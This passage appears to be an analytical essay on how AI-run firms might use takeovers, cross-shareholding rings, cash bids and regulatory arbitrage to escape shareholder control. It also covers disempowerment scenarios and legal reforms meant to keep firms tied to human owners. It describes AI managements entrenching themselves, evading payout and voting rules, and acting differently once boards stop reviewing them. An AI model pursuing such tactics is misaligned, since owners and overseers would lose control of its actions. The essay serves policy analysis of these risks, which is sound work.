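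A growth-seeking management also won't borrow to pay out cash unless somebody forces it to. Goodyear borrowed to escape Goldsmith. The oil companies Phillips and Unocal did so to escape other raiders, and Jensen reports that their restructurings, together with a voluntary one at Arco, produced gains of 20% to 35% for shareholders. Without credible bidders, an AI management would have little reason to do the same.

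### Where the chain may stop

Each takeover makes the winner larger, and fewer firms can then afford to buy it. In his book *Take-overs* (1971) and a 1975 article, the economist Ajit Singh found that low profits only slightly raised a British listed company's risk of takeover, and that size protected it much better than high profits did. A large company with poor profits was safer than a small one with good profits. Managers who fear a takeover might therefore do better to expand than to serve their owners.

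*Eat or Be Eaten* (Gary Gorton, Matthias Kahl and Richard Rosen, 2009) models managers who buy other firms to avoid being bought. In the model, a firm can buy only a smaller one, and managers value keeping control. Suppose firm A has assets of 100, B has 90 and C has 30. B's managers fear that A will buy B, so they pay 40 for C, although it is worth only 30. B's shareholders lose 10, but B now has assets of 120, so A can no longer buy it. B can buy A instead, which gives A's managers a reason to buy another firm too. One defensive purchase can set off a wave of others, none of which makes any company better run.

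Some purchases that look overpriced serve the owners. *Value-Maximizing Managers, Value-Increasing Mergers and Overbidding* (2003) considers takeover targets that own a valuable technology. If the technology would add 20 to a bidder's value, but would cost the bidder 15 if a rival got it, the bidder can reasonably pay up to 35. At a price between 20 and 35 it appears to overpay, but its shareholders would be worse off if the rival won. A growth-seeking AI could use this argument to defend almost any purchase, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

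Size does not fully protect a firm from takeover, as Paramount showed when it bought the much larger Warner Bros. Discovery, but Paramount had the backing of one of the world's richest families. An AI-run firm of Paramount's size might have to raise money from other AI-run firms, which might prefer not to encourage bids against firms like themselves.

AI-run firms could also leave one another alone without any agreement. In 1982 Bendix, a maker of car parts, made a hostile bid for the defence contractor Martin Marietta, which responded with a bid for Bendix. A third company, Allied, ended up buying Bendix, and Martin Marietta stayed independent. Suppose that control of a firm is worth 60 to its management, that an attack costs 5, and that the winner ends up running both firms. If the attacker wins with probability p, it can expect

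60p − 60(1 − p) − 5.

This is positive only if p is above 54%, so two evenly matched managements would not attack each other, but a stronger one would still attack a weaker one. No experiment has tested whether AI-run bidders behave this way, although models fixed prices in the vending machine simulations, which suggests that some might also openly agree on a truce.

### Firms that own one another

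A group of firms can shut out bidders more completely by holding each other's shares. Suppose seven AI-run firms each have assets of 100, and each owns 10% of every other. The value V of a firm is its own assets plus its stakes in the other six:

V = 100 + 6 × 10% × V,

which gives V = 250. The seven firms appear to be worth 1,750 together, although their assets are only 700. People own the remaining 40% of each firm. That is worth 100 per firm, or 700 in total, so human owners still have a claim on all the assets. But they have only 40% of the votes, and the firms' managements cast the other 60%.

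The firms can build this ring without using up resources. If each starts with assets of 100 and only human shareholders, it can issue new shares worth 150 to the other six and spend the 150 it receives on their new shares. Exchange rules might give the human owners a vote on such a large share issue. If they approved it, they could never again win a vote that the managements jointly opposed.

Even if every human owner supported a challenger in a proxy fight, the incumbent would win 60% to 40%. A bidder that bought every human-held share in a firm would still need the shares or votes of at least two other managements. At a 25% premium, each of those managements would gain about 6 by selling its stake. But the target owns 10% of each seller, so the bidder would also acquire some of the votes that protect the seller's own management.

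The ring also hides bad management. If one firm wastes 40 of its assets, its value falls by 18%, from 250 to about 205, whereas an independent firm would lose 40%. The other six firms fall by less than 4% each. The human owners together still lose the full 40, but no single share price shows it. Payouts are also harder to obtain. When a firm in the ring pays a dividend of 10, people receive only 4. The other firms receive 6, which people get only if those firms pass it on.

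Japanese companies have long held shares in one another, partly to keep out hostile and foreign buyers. Each stake was usually small, but friendly companies, banks and insurers together often held a majority. Pickens owned about a quarter of Koito but could not get a seat on its board. The Japanese system had a check that the ring lacks, because a company's main bank had lent it money and could intervene if it got into serious trouble. Japanese companies have sold many of these holdings since the 1990s, which has helped activists campaign there.

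Section 160(c) of Delaware's corporation law addresses a simpler version of the problem. It bars a company's shares from being voted by the company itself, or by another company in which it holds, directly or indirectly, a majority of the votes for directors. Otherwise managers could put the company's shares in a subsidiary and use them to re-elect themselves. In the ring, no firm holds more than 10% of the votes in any other, and even counting indirect stakes, each firm has an interest of only about 23% in another's assets. The section's test is what one corporation holds, so it doesn't matter that the seven hold 60% between them. Japan's rule against such voting applies when one company holds a quarter of the other's votes, so it wouldn't cover the ring either.

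### What the owners are left holding

The target's former shareholders may receive cash or shares in the bidder, and the difference can matter more to human owners than the price. Suppose the growth-seeking bidder is worth 200, including 140 in cash, and buys the company that is worth 100 under its incumbent and 90 under the bidder. The same people own both companies through index funds. The bidder can pay 140 in cash, or it can keep its cash and issue new shares:

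| What the human owners have | Bidder pays cash | Bidder pays in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 140 | 0 |
| Shares in the larger AI-run firm | 150 | 290 |
| Total | 290 | 290 |
| Total if the firm then invests its 140 at 3% | 290 | 202.5 |

The bidder's owners lose 10 on the purchase whether it pays in cash or shares. But a bidder that pays in shares still has 140 to spend, and if it invests this at 3% when owners require 8%, the money is worth only 52.5 to them. A cash bid therefore works like a payout, even when the bidder is not trying to benefit any company's owners. Jensen argued similarly that when oil companies' purchases of retailers and office equipment makers failed, the acquirers' shareholders lost, but the cash went to other shareholders instead of into worthless projects.

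People who receive cash have to reinvest it. If they buy existing shares, the money only passes to another investor, and an AI-run firm gets it back only by selling new shares. But if most large companies are AI-run and seek growth, investors have few good places to put their money. They would bid up the price of the remaining companies that serve their owners and earn less on them.

Shareholders who are paid in the bidder's shares become part-owners of a larger firm that is harder to buy, and they bear the risk that those shares are overpriced. *Do Stock Mergers Create Value for Acquirers?* compared companies that used their own shares to buy others with companies whose bids failed for unrelated reasons. The unsuccessful bidders' shares did significantly worse afterwards, which suggests that overvalued companies protect their long-term shareholders by exchanging shares for real businesses.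 When AOL bought Time Warner with its own shares at the height of the internet boom, Time Warner's shareholders bore much of the loss from the later collapse. An AI management that was good at raising its company's share price could make many such acquisitions.

A firm in the ring would have a reason to pay cash, though. If it issued new shares worth 100 to buy an outside company worth 100, human owners would hold 200 of its total value of 350, or 57% of the votes, which is enough to dismiss the management. If it paid cash, the management would keep its majority, and the outside company's former owners would have no vote in the ring.

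## Whether firms that pay their owners survive competition

A firm that pays its owners can disappear without anyone buying it. It can't invest the money it pays out, so a rival that keeps all its earnings may eventually outgrow it. If competition worked this way, human owners could lose out even without takeovers.

### Growth from retained earnings

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, expressed this argument as an equation. His premise is that firms depend for their growth on retained earnings, the part of their earnings that they keep. For all the firms in an economy together,

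retained earnings = output − wages − payments to households for capital − depreciation − net taxes.

The payments for capital are dividends and interest. Those that one firm pays to another cancel out, because the money stays with firms.

Suppose a firm with assets of 100 produces output worth 60 a year. It pays 35 in wages, 5 in tax, and 4 to its shareholders and lenders, and loses 10 to depreciation. It keeps the remaining 6 and grows by 6%. An identical firm that pays its shareholders and lenders nothing keeps 10 and grows by 10%.

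Pueyo concluded that firms paying profits to households would "probably be outcompeted" by firms that are owned by other firms or that, like nonprofits, have no effective owners. Nobody would have to program firms to seek growth, because the fastest-growing ones would make up more and more of the economy whatever their designers had intended. He compared people who live on firms' profits to parasites. Parasites die in large numbers and survive by reproducing quickly, which shareholders can't do. In the end, firms would produce mainly for one another's investment, which would serve no purpose.

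Pueyo's thought experiment assumes that governments hardly interfere with markets and that technology has almost no limits. His premise about retained earnings is also open to question, since firms can issue shares or borrow, and investors supply that money because they expect a return. Nonprofits already pay no dividends, yet they haven't displaced ordinary companies in most industries, partly because they have no shares to sell when they need money. A firm without owners would have a clear advantage only once it could finance itself.

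*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a similar turning point for competing lineages of AI systems. A lineage can give up some reproduction either to serve people, who then help it recover from shocks, or to build its own ability to recover. Once self-repair becomes productive enough, selection favours lineages that stop serving people over those that do both. More effective human help delays the switch. The model isn't about companies, but payouts may work a little like this service, because a firm with a record of paying investors can ask them for money in a bad year. A firm that could always fund its own recovery would no longer have that reason to pay them.

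### An economy that no longer needs people

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagined how companies might gradually come to ignore people. Managers adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside companies. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so any harm they do is hard to prove in court. By the time people realise that the companies are using up farmland and water that humans need, nobody can stop them.

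Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks and regulators trying to keep up. It ended the same way each time. He argued that competitive pressure can produce the same result whichever company takes each step, so correcting one company might not be enough. The stories are not evidence that this will happen, and they include little detail about how shareholders lose control of companies they own.

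*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a more general reason to worry. The economy serves people largely because it needs them as workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI replaced most workers, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

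Kulveit and colleagues distinguished two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy or become wealthier, but they control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

The first outcome can lead to the second where supply is fixed. Suppose people's incomes rise tenfold while richer AI-run firms push the price of farmland up twentyfold. A person who has to buy or rent land can then afford only half as much as before. Pueyo cited the role of biofuels in recent famines as an example of other uses competing with basic needs. People who already own their land would be safer, as long as nobody could force them to sell it.

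### Whether owners have to lose

A firm can retain its profits without making its shareholders poorer. An AI that serves shareholders could automate as fully as any rival, trade with the same partners and reinvest almost everything, and still let them decide how to use the proceeds. If the firm earns 10% a year, 100 retained for 20 years grows to 673, and shareholders whose votes still count can then demand a payout. Retention harms shareholders if they could have earned more elsewhere or can no longer get the money out.

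They might lose that power gradually, because a board that stops to review its AI's decisions slows the company down. Suppose two competing firms both have such reviews. A firm that drops them takes profits of 10 from a rival that keeps them, but its unsupervised AI then makes decisions that cost its own owners 6. The first firm's owners gain or lose:

| | Rival keeps reviews | Rival drops reviews |
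|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps reviews | 0 | −10 |
| Firm drops reviews | +4 | −6 |

Each board does better by dropping its reviews, whatever the other does, so both drop them and the owners of each firm lose 6. The same thing can happen with each later safeguard. Both boards would prefer an agreement to keep their reviews, but antitrust law may make competitors wary of agreeing to slow down.

If the AI served its owners equally well when nobody was checking, they would lose nothing by dropping the reviews. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 reply to Kulveit and colleagues, points out that an owner could compete by letting an AI make as much money as possible without oversight. On this view, an AI that departs from its owners' wishes as soon as they stop checking was never serving them properly. Competition would make that failing more harmful and more expensive to correct, but wouldn't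 cause it.

According to the reply, there is also no apparent reason why competition would make AI systems the owners of capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are by default people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from new copies could push their pay down to little more than the cost of running them. The reply predicts that wealth will become very concentrated, since people without shares would depend on taxes and transfers. It also gives a rough guess that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That number deserves little weight, because the reply is a set of rough notes prepared in a couple of days. But the reply is right that the argument from competition still needs to explain how people stop being the owners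 or why ownership stops being useful to them.

### How quickly a firm falls behind

Even if payouts do slow a firm down, the effect may be too small to matter. Take two firms of equal size that earn the same yearly return r on their assets. One keeps everything, and the other pays out a fraction d of its assets each year. The number of years until the first is twice as large as the second is

ln 2 ÷ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 + r − d)].

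| Return on assets | Payout | Growth of the paying firm | Years until its rival is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% of earnings | 9% | 76 |
| 10% | 50% of earnings | 5% | 15 |
| 100% | 10% of earnings | 90% | 14 |
| 100% | 1% of assets | 99% | 138 |

The firm in the first row falls behind very slowly. After 76 years it has grown to almost 700 times its original size, while its rival has grown to almost 1,400 times its own. A firm that pays out half its earnings, as in the second row, falls behind much faster.

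When firms grow faster, one that pays out a given percentage of its earnings falls behind its rival sooner. At a return of 100%, a firm that pays out a tenth of its earnings is half its rival's size within 14 years. But its owners would need far less than a tenth of its earnings to live well. If they took 1% of assets, as the owners in the first row do, the firm would take 138 years to fall to half its rival's size.

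The rival would also have to double in size 138 times, which no economy could sustain. If the boom lasted 20 years, the rival would grow to about a million times its original size, and the paying firm would be about 10% smaller than the rival. An owner whose yearly payout began at $1,000 would by then receive more than $900 million a year. Long before that, the firms would run short of land, energy or customers, and their returns would fall.

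These figures assume that both firms can invest everything they keep at the same return. If good projects run out, the firm that keeps its earnings has to accept worse ones, and its size advantage shrinks. It still grows larger than the firm that pays its owners, even when its investments earn less than the owners could earn elsewhere. Selection for size would therefore favour a firm that invests at 3% over one that returns the money to owners who could earn 8%.

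A firm's size is also a poor measure of how its owners are doing. A firm that pays its owners may shrink relative to other firms, but if the owners use the payouts to buy new shares or start other companies, they still own what that money earns. Their share of total wealth falls only to the extent that they spend more of their income than others do.

### When new firms do most of the growing

Owners could fall behind much faster if most of the growth happened in companies they didn't own. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats in many countries owned most of the capital and dominated politics, but much of the growth that followed came from factories, mines and railways. An industrialist could borrow enough for one factory and use its profits to build the next. A landowner who knew a field's value to a farmer but not to a factory owner couldn't charge rent that captured the whole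 gain. Many aristocrats stayed rich, but as a class they lost most of their economic importance.

People who own today's large companies through index funds could end up in a similar position. Suppose those companies are worth 100 and grow by 10% a year, while new AI-run firms are worth 1 and double every year. The new firms would overtake the old ones in less than eight years, even if the old ones never paid a dividend. Index funds might not be able to buy shares in the new firms early on, because fast-growing companies can stay private for years and securities laws often keep ordinary investors from buying private shares.

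If the new firms belonged to their founders and early investors, wealth would move from many people to a few. It would pass out of human ownership only if some firms had no human owners, or if AI managements kept part of the returns for their own purposes. Losing returns this way would slow the growth of human-owned capital as much as paying the same amount to its owners, but the owners would receive nothing. If 10% of the yearly return on human-owned capital went to ownerless firms, and all capital grew at 100% a year before that loss, people's share of total wealth would halve in about 14 years.

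Takeovers could give a large company's shareholders part of the growth of new firms, provided that the company bought the firms while they were small and didn't pay the founders for all of that growth in advance. Index fund investors would then own some of the new economy without having to find the new firms themselves.

### What takeovers add

In one of Critch's stories, an organisation run entirely by software makes a fortune on the stock market and buys controlling shares in many large real estate companies. It uses robots to build free homes and wins over existing homeowners with gifts of cars and yachts. Almost everyone is pleased. People lose control of an important industry, but at that point they have more property than before.

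A takeover can replace an owner-serving firm within months, while the gap in the first row of the table takes 76 years to open. But the buyer has to pay the owners, and how the owners fare afterwards depends on where they can invest the money.

Suppose people own a firm worth 100 that earns 10% and pays out 1% of its assets each year. Another firm has assets of 300, earns 10%, pays out nothing and has no human owners. People start with 25% of the total. The ownerless firm now offers 125 in cash for the paying firm. After 30 years, the results are:

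| What people do | Their wealth | Their share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the firm and spend the payouts | 1,327 | 20% |
| Keep the firm and reinvest the payouts at 10% | 1,745 | 25% |
| Sell, then earn 10% on the money | 2,181 | 31% |
| Sell, then earn 5% on the money | 540 | 10% |

The sale helps people who can buy shares in another good company, because they keep the premium of 25 and it grows with everything else. If ownerless firms have already bought all the good companies, people may have to accept a return of 5% a year. In less than five years, they would have less than if they had kept the firm and reinvested its payouts. Nobody has taken anything from them, and after 30 years they have more than four times what they received in the sale, but their wealth has fallen sharply relative to the economy.

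Shareholders who expected this would ask for far more than 125. The remaining owner-serving companies would also rise in price, making each further takeover more expensive. An ownerless firm that kept buying at such prices would hand a large part of its resources to people.

Takeovers can also slow the selection that Pueyo described. As long as some bidders serve their own owners, Marris's floor limits how far a firm with ordinary shares can overinvest. But nobody can make a tender offer for a firm that has no shares, and a group of firms that hold each other's shares is almost as safe from takeover.

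Ownerless firms can therefore buy owned firms, but not the reverse. If they bought 2% of owner-serving firms each year and nobody founded new ones, half would be gone in about 34 years. That is slow for a takeover market but more than twice as fast as the payout race in the first row. New companies could make up for the loss if people still had money to start them and good opportunities to invest in.

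### Three conditions for keeping property

Property protects people who lose their positions only if it is secure. A cash payment is worth little if a government or a powerful firm can later take it away. Kulveit and colleagues warn that states funded by taxes on AI profits, rather than on their citizens' work, would have little incentive to represent those citizens. People who live on dividends would also be more vulnerable than people with jobs, because if they lose their assets they may have no wage with which to start again.

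Owners also have to be free to refuse a sale. If they are, a growth-seeking buyer has to offer them something they prefer to their shares. But a squeeze-out can force a shareholder to sell at 125 even if they expect to earn only 5% on the money, and a two-part offer like the one Unocal resisted can pressure shareholders into accepting a worse price.

Finally, people need shareholder votes that still give them control of the firm. The argument that an owner-serving firm can safely reinvest everything relies on its owners being able to stop the reinvestment one day. A firm that earns 10% a year and pays its owners nothing for 30 years grows to more than 17 times its original size. Shareholders can then claim that wealth if they can still elect a board that controls the AI. Otherwise, they will receive only what management chooses to give them.

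## Legal rules that would tie takeovers to human owners

Shareholders can control an AI-run firm only through the directors they elect. In most countries the law still requires those directors to be people, but it doesn't require them to do much. If it required more, or gave human owners more say in takeovers, growth-seeking bidders might win less often.

### What human directors have to do

Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person but allows a board to have a single member. Stock exchanges require a listed company to have at least three directors on its audit committee. The natural-person rule doesn't cover officers, so a company could apparently make an AI its chief executive.

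A board can also delegate most of its powers to a committee of one director, though that committee can't approve a merger agreement that needs a shareholder vote. A bidder that buys shares for cash in a tender offer doesn't need such an agreement, so its AI might need only one person's approval. That person may rely in good faith on experts whom the company selected with reasonable care. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), directors who use AI for oversight don't have to understand how the model works, but they must validate and supervise it, and Delaware law doesn't protect blind reliance. Montagnani and Passador (2026) observe that algorithms already effectively determine some board decisions.

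Delaware also lets a company's charter give the board's powers to another "person or persons". An AI isn't a legal person, but a company is, so a charter might give those powers to a company controlled by software. It is unclear whether a court would accept this. In *The Impact of AI and New Technologies on Corporate Governance and Regulation*, Petrin (2024) expects lawmakers to eventually drop the requirement for human directors. Shareholders might then appoint an AI system as their board and switch to another if dissatisfied.

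### Companies controlled by software

The law is looser for limited liability companies (LLCs), whose owners, called members, can set most of the internal rules by contract. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how a person could found an LLC, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw. The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued that an LLC without members would not be valid. In another version of Bayern's method, two LLCs are each other's only member.

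LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) accepts that algorithms can lawfully control companies in most countries, but argues that this is dangerous because such companies could hide what they are while they accumulate wealth. Bayern (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019) doubts that courts could easily stop them. Somebody who sells a house to an LLC has no right to see its operating agreement, and it is unclear who could sue or what they would challenge. American rules require a bidder for a listed company to disclose who controls it, which would make it harder for an AI-run bidder to hide but wouldn't stop the bid.

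Delaware may soon offer AI-run companies their own legal form, though in July 2026 this was still a proposal. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe an "artificial intelligence company", which the state would first test under relaxed rules. Nay runs the company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, each such company would have a single human or corporate member, who would have to keep it funded and would be shielded from its debts. Patibanda-Sanchez had earlier told a state commission that AI agents could be used to buy companies, Government Technology reports. A company with one member can't receive a tender offer, but if that member were a listed company, shareholders could fight over control of the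 member.

*How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, also proposes a legal form for AI-run companies, the A-corp. AI systems would run an A-corp, but identifiable people would have to own it, and a change of owner would take effect only after public registration. Requiring human owners would rule out the LLC without members, but it might not rule out the ring of seven firms that own one another. If only people could hold shares, A-corps could not form a ring, but they could not take one another over either. If the law required only that ownership trace back to people, it would allow the ring, because people ultimately own everything in it.

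Arbel, Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that A-corps would speed up human disempowerment. They reply that the returns from automation might otherwise go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could limit an A-corp's size until it had a good record, or require developers to train AI systems in different ways so that they didn't all share the same goals. Both rules would help with takeovers, because a bad bidder is harder to replace if it is large, and no better bidder could replace it if they all had the same goals.

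But the reply depends on governments still being willing and able to act, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. It also does little for scattered shareholders. According to a footnote, an owner whose AI has different goals might take all the assets as dividends and close the firm. A single owner can do that, but ten thousand shareholders would first have to elect a board willing to do it.

### Bills against AI personhood and AI officers

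Many state legislators want to restrict AI's legal status instead. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts such bills in 12 states since 2022. By September 2026, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had enacted theirs. Tennessee's law, which the bill tracker FastDemocracy dates to April 2026, excludes AI from the legal meaning of "person". Its sponsors cited companies that appointed robots as chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Yet the four laws don't settle whether something that isn't a person may run a company, and Tennessee recognises organisations that govern themselves through an algorithm.

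Some state bills address this gap. Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI from leadership positions in businesses (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Its last listed hearing was in November 2025 (Ohio House of Representatives, 2025, *House Bill 469*). A Missouri bill, which a Senate committee heard in March 2026, would bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI personhood 94 to 2 the same month (The Regulatory Review, 2026, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*). None of the three bills was in force by September.

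Such bans would do little to restrain an AI-run bidder, because a human could hold the title of chief executive and follow the system's advice. American courts also generally decide disputes about a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it is registered, so a Missouri ban would not apply to a Delaware company with headquarters in St. Louis.

### One vote per share

Legislators could instead change the rules for takeovers. Most of the rules below were designed for human managers, so their effects on AI-run bidders are inferred here from economic models of takeovers, not from claims made by the rules' designers.

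Grossman and Hart showed that unequal votes can give a growth-seeking bidder an advantage. A rule of one vote per share would remove that advantage. The Delaware Code lets companies issue several classes of shares with different powers. In 1988 the American securities regulator, the SEC, tried to stop exchanges from listing companies that took votes away from existing shareholders. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, sued, and a court struck the rule down in 1990.

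Strict equality would prevent founders from keeping enough votes to supervise managers, and a chain of companies could evade it. Suppose a firm owns 51% of one company, which owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third. The firm controls the third company with a claim on only

51% × 51% × 51% = 13%

of its cash flow. In the auction between a growth-seeker and an owner-serving rival, a growth-seeker competing for the top of such a chain could win with a private benefit of about 7, instead of more than 50.

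### The British rules

The UK Takeover Code, which the Takeover Panel has administered since 1968, protects shareholders when control changes hands privately. Anyone who reaches 30% of a company's votes must offer to buy all the other shares in cash, at the highest price they paid in the previous 12 months. This requirement is a version of the equal opportunity rule that Bebchuk analysed, so it blocks harmful sales of control but also some that would help everyone.

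A bidder can avoid the rule by stopping just below 30%. The Code treats investors who cooperate under an agreement or understanding as a single holder, so three human-run funds that agreed to take 29% each would trigger the rule. Three funds that run on copies of the same AI model might vote identically without any agreement, so the Panel would struggle to prove that they had one.

The Code also helps shareholders refuse a bad offer by requiring a successful bid to stay open for at least another 14 days. If a growth-seeker offered 95 for shares worth 100, shareholders could refuse at first and still get 95 if the bid succeeded, so the bid should fail. Bebchuk proposed a remedy for the same problem in the United States in 1985.

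Under the principle of board neutrality, a British target's directors can't block a bid, for instance by issuing new shares or selling valuable assets, without shareholders' approval. This removes the protection that poison pills give to American incumbents. But an AI management could prepare before any bid was in prospect by signing loans that fall due if control changes. Neutrality also leaves the decision to people who may own the shares for only a few weeks, and who want the highest price and have no reason to care who pays it. When the American food company Kraft bid for Cadbury in 2009, short-term investors' stake in Cadbury rose from 5% to about 30%, according to its chairman, Roger Carr.

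### A vote for the bidder's shareholders

The bidder's shareholders have a reason to care, because they bear the loss if the bidder overpays. Until July 2024, a British listed company generally needed its shareholders' approval for any acquisition above about a quarter of its own size. In *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?* (2016), Marco Becht, Andrea Polo and Stefano Rossi found that acquirers' shareholders gained 8 cents per dollar spent on deals large enough to require a vote, but lost money overall on smaller deals. The comparison of deals near the threshold suggests that the vote itself contributed to this difference.

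This rule could change who wins the auction. The growth-seeker's shareholders should reject any price above 90, because the target would be worth only 90 to them, while the target's shareholders would normally refuse anything below 100. The owner-serving bidder would then win. The rule would work even if the AI didn't fear being replaced, because losing the vote would stop it from buying the company it wanted.

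A vote by the bidder's shareholders causes delay, and a target may prefer a bidder that doesn't need one. British regulators abolished the vote requirement because they wanted to make London more attractive to companies. Shareholders can also have mixed motives. Gregor Matvos and Michael Ostrovsky found in 2008 that funds were more likely to support a purchase that hurt the acquirer if they also held shares in the target.

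Kraft avoided a shareholder vote when it bought Cadbury. Its largest shareholder, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, opposed its plan to issue new shares for the deal. Kraft sold its frozen pizza business and offered more cash and fewer shares, so it no longer needed shareholder approval under American exchange rules. A growth-seeking AI with plenty of cash could avoid a vote in the same way unless the rule covered cash purchases. It could also make many small acquisitions, so a good rule would count several years of acquisitions together.

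### Votes that companies hold in one another

None of these votes would help in the ring, where the managements cast 60% of the votes in every firm. The limits in Delaware and Japan don't apply to stakes of 10%. France is stricter and bars two companies from owning each other's shares if one holds more than 10% of the other, but stakes of exactly 10% would still be legal.

A stronger rule would bar a company from voting its shares in any firm that owned shares in it. In the ring, people would then cast all the votes with their 40% of the shares. But the seven firms could get around the rule by rearranging their holdings. If each owned 20% of the next three firms around a circle, no two would own shares in each other, and the managements would still have 60% of the votes in every firm. The rule would therefore have to cover longer chains of ownership. It would then also apply to insurers and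 other companies with small, accidental links, so it would need to exempt stakes below a minimum size.

### Compulsory payouts

Cash that a firm has paid out can't finance its next acquisition. Chile requires listed companies to distribute at least 30% of their yearly profit unless all shareholders agree otherwise. In 1936 the United States began taxing undistributed profits at rates of up to 27%, but Congress cut the tax to almost nothing two years later after strong opposition from business.

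A fixed percentage works poorly for a young firm with many good projects, because the firm would have to pay out money and then ask investors for it back. In *Shareholder Dividend Options* (1995), the law professor Zohar Goshen proposed a more flexible rule that would let shareholders, rather than managers, decide whether to take their share of the earnings in cash. Shareholders who could earn 8% elsewhere would take the cash from a firm that earns 3% on the money it reinvests.

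An AI could evade either version by spending the money before it became profit. Suppose a firm earns 10 and has to pay out 3. If it spends another 5 on advertising that brings in customers but little income, it reports a profit of 5 and pays out 1.5. Accountants would have to decide which spending was wasteful, and shareholders and managers already disagree about that.

### A vote reserved for people

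A more radical rule would let only people, including those who own shares through funds, vote on a change of control. The rule follows from the ring model, not from any existing takeover law, though Carr made a similar proposal to deny votes to investors who buy shares during a bid. In the ring, a takeover would then need the support of people holding just over 20% of the shares, whatever the managements wanted. If the same rule applied to the bidder, people would also have to approve its largest purchases.

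The main difficulty would be identifying the human owners, because shares often pass through brokers, pension funds and insurers before they reach anyone who could vote. Fund companies have begun to let some investors choose how to vote, but many may ignore the option or ask an AI to choose. A growth-seeking firm could also pay people to hold shares in their own names and vote as it directed. A public ownership register like the one proposed for A-corps would make such arrangements easier to detect, but it would reduce shareholders' privacy somewhat.

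### Who would gain from stricter rules

Most of these rules, except board neutrality, would also protect managers who deserve to lose their jobs. If votes and paperwork raised the cost of a bid from 5 to 10, the incumbent at a company that could be worth 140 could keep its value as low as 130, instead of 135, without attracting a bid. The higher cost might also deter the only owner-serving bidder. A vote of the bidder's shareholders should do less harm than a general delay, because an owner-serving bidder has a good chance of winning it.

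AI-run firms would have reason to support rules that obstruct bids against them and to fight rules that limit their own purchases. Human managers have done this successfully. In *The Political Economy of Takeover Statutes* (1987), Roberta Romano found that a single large company, such as the insurer Aetna in Connecticut, had often promoted a state's law against takeovers. Legislators could easily present such a law as a defence of human owners against AI.

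Firms can also move their registration to another state. After a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package in 2024, Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company's registration to Texas. The following year, Delaware made it harder to sue over deals with controlling shareholders. States may compete for AI-run firms in the same way. A Delaware senator said that testing AI agents in corporate governance would put the state "ahead of other states", according to Delaware News (2025). LoPucki expected this competition to make it almost impossible for any one government to regulate companies under algorithmic control.

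Shareholders normally have to approve a company's decision to move its registration to another state, but this helps only if people hold the votes. Stock exchange rules are harder to escape than those of a single state, because they apply wherever a listed company is registered, and a firm that needs investors' money has a reason to stay listed. A firm that could finance all its growth from earnings would not need a listing, but governments could still regulate it where it owned land, ran computers or sold products.
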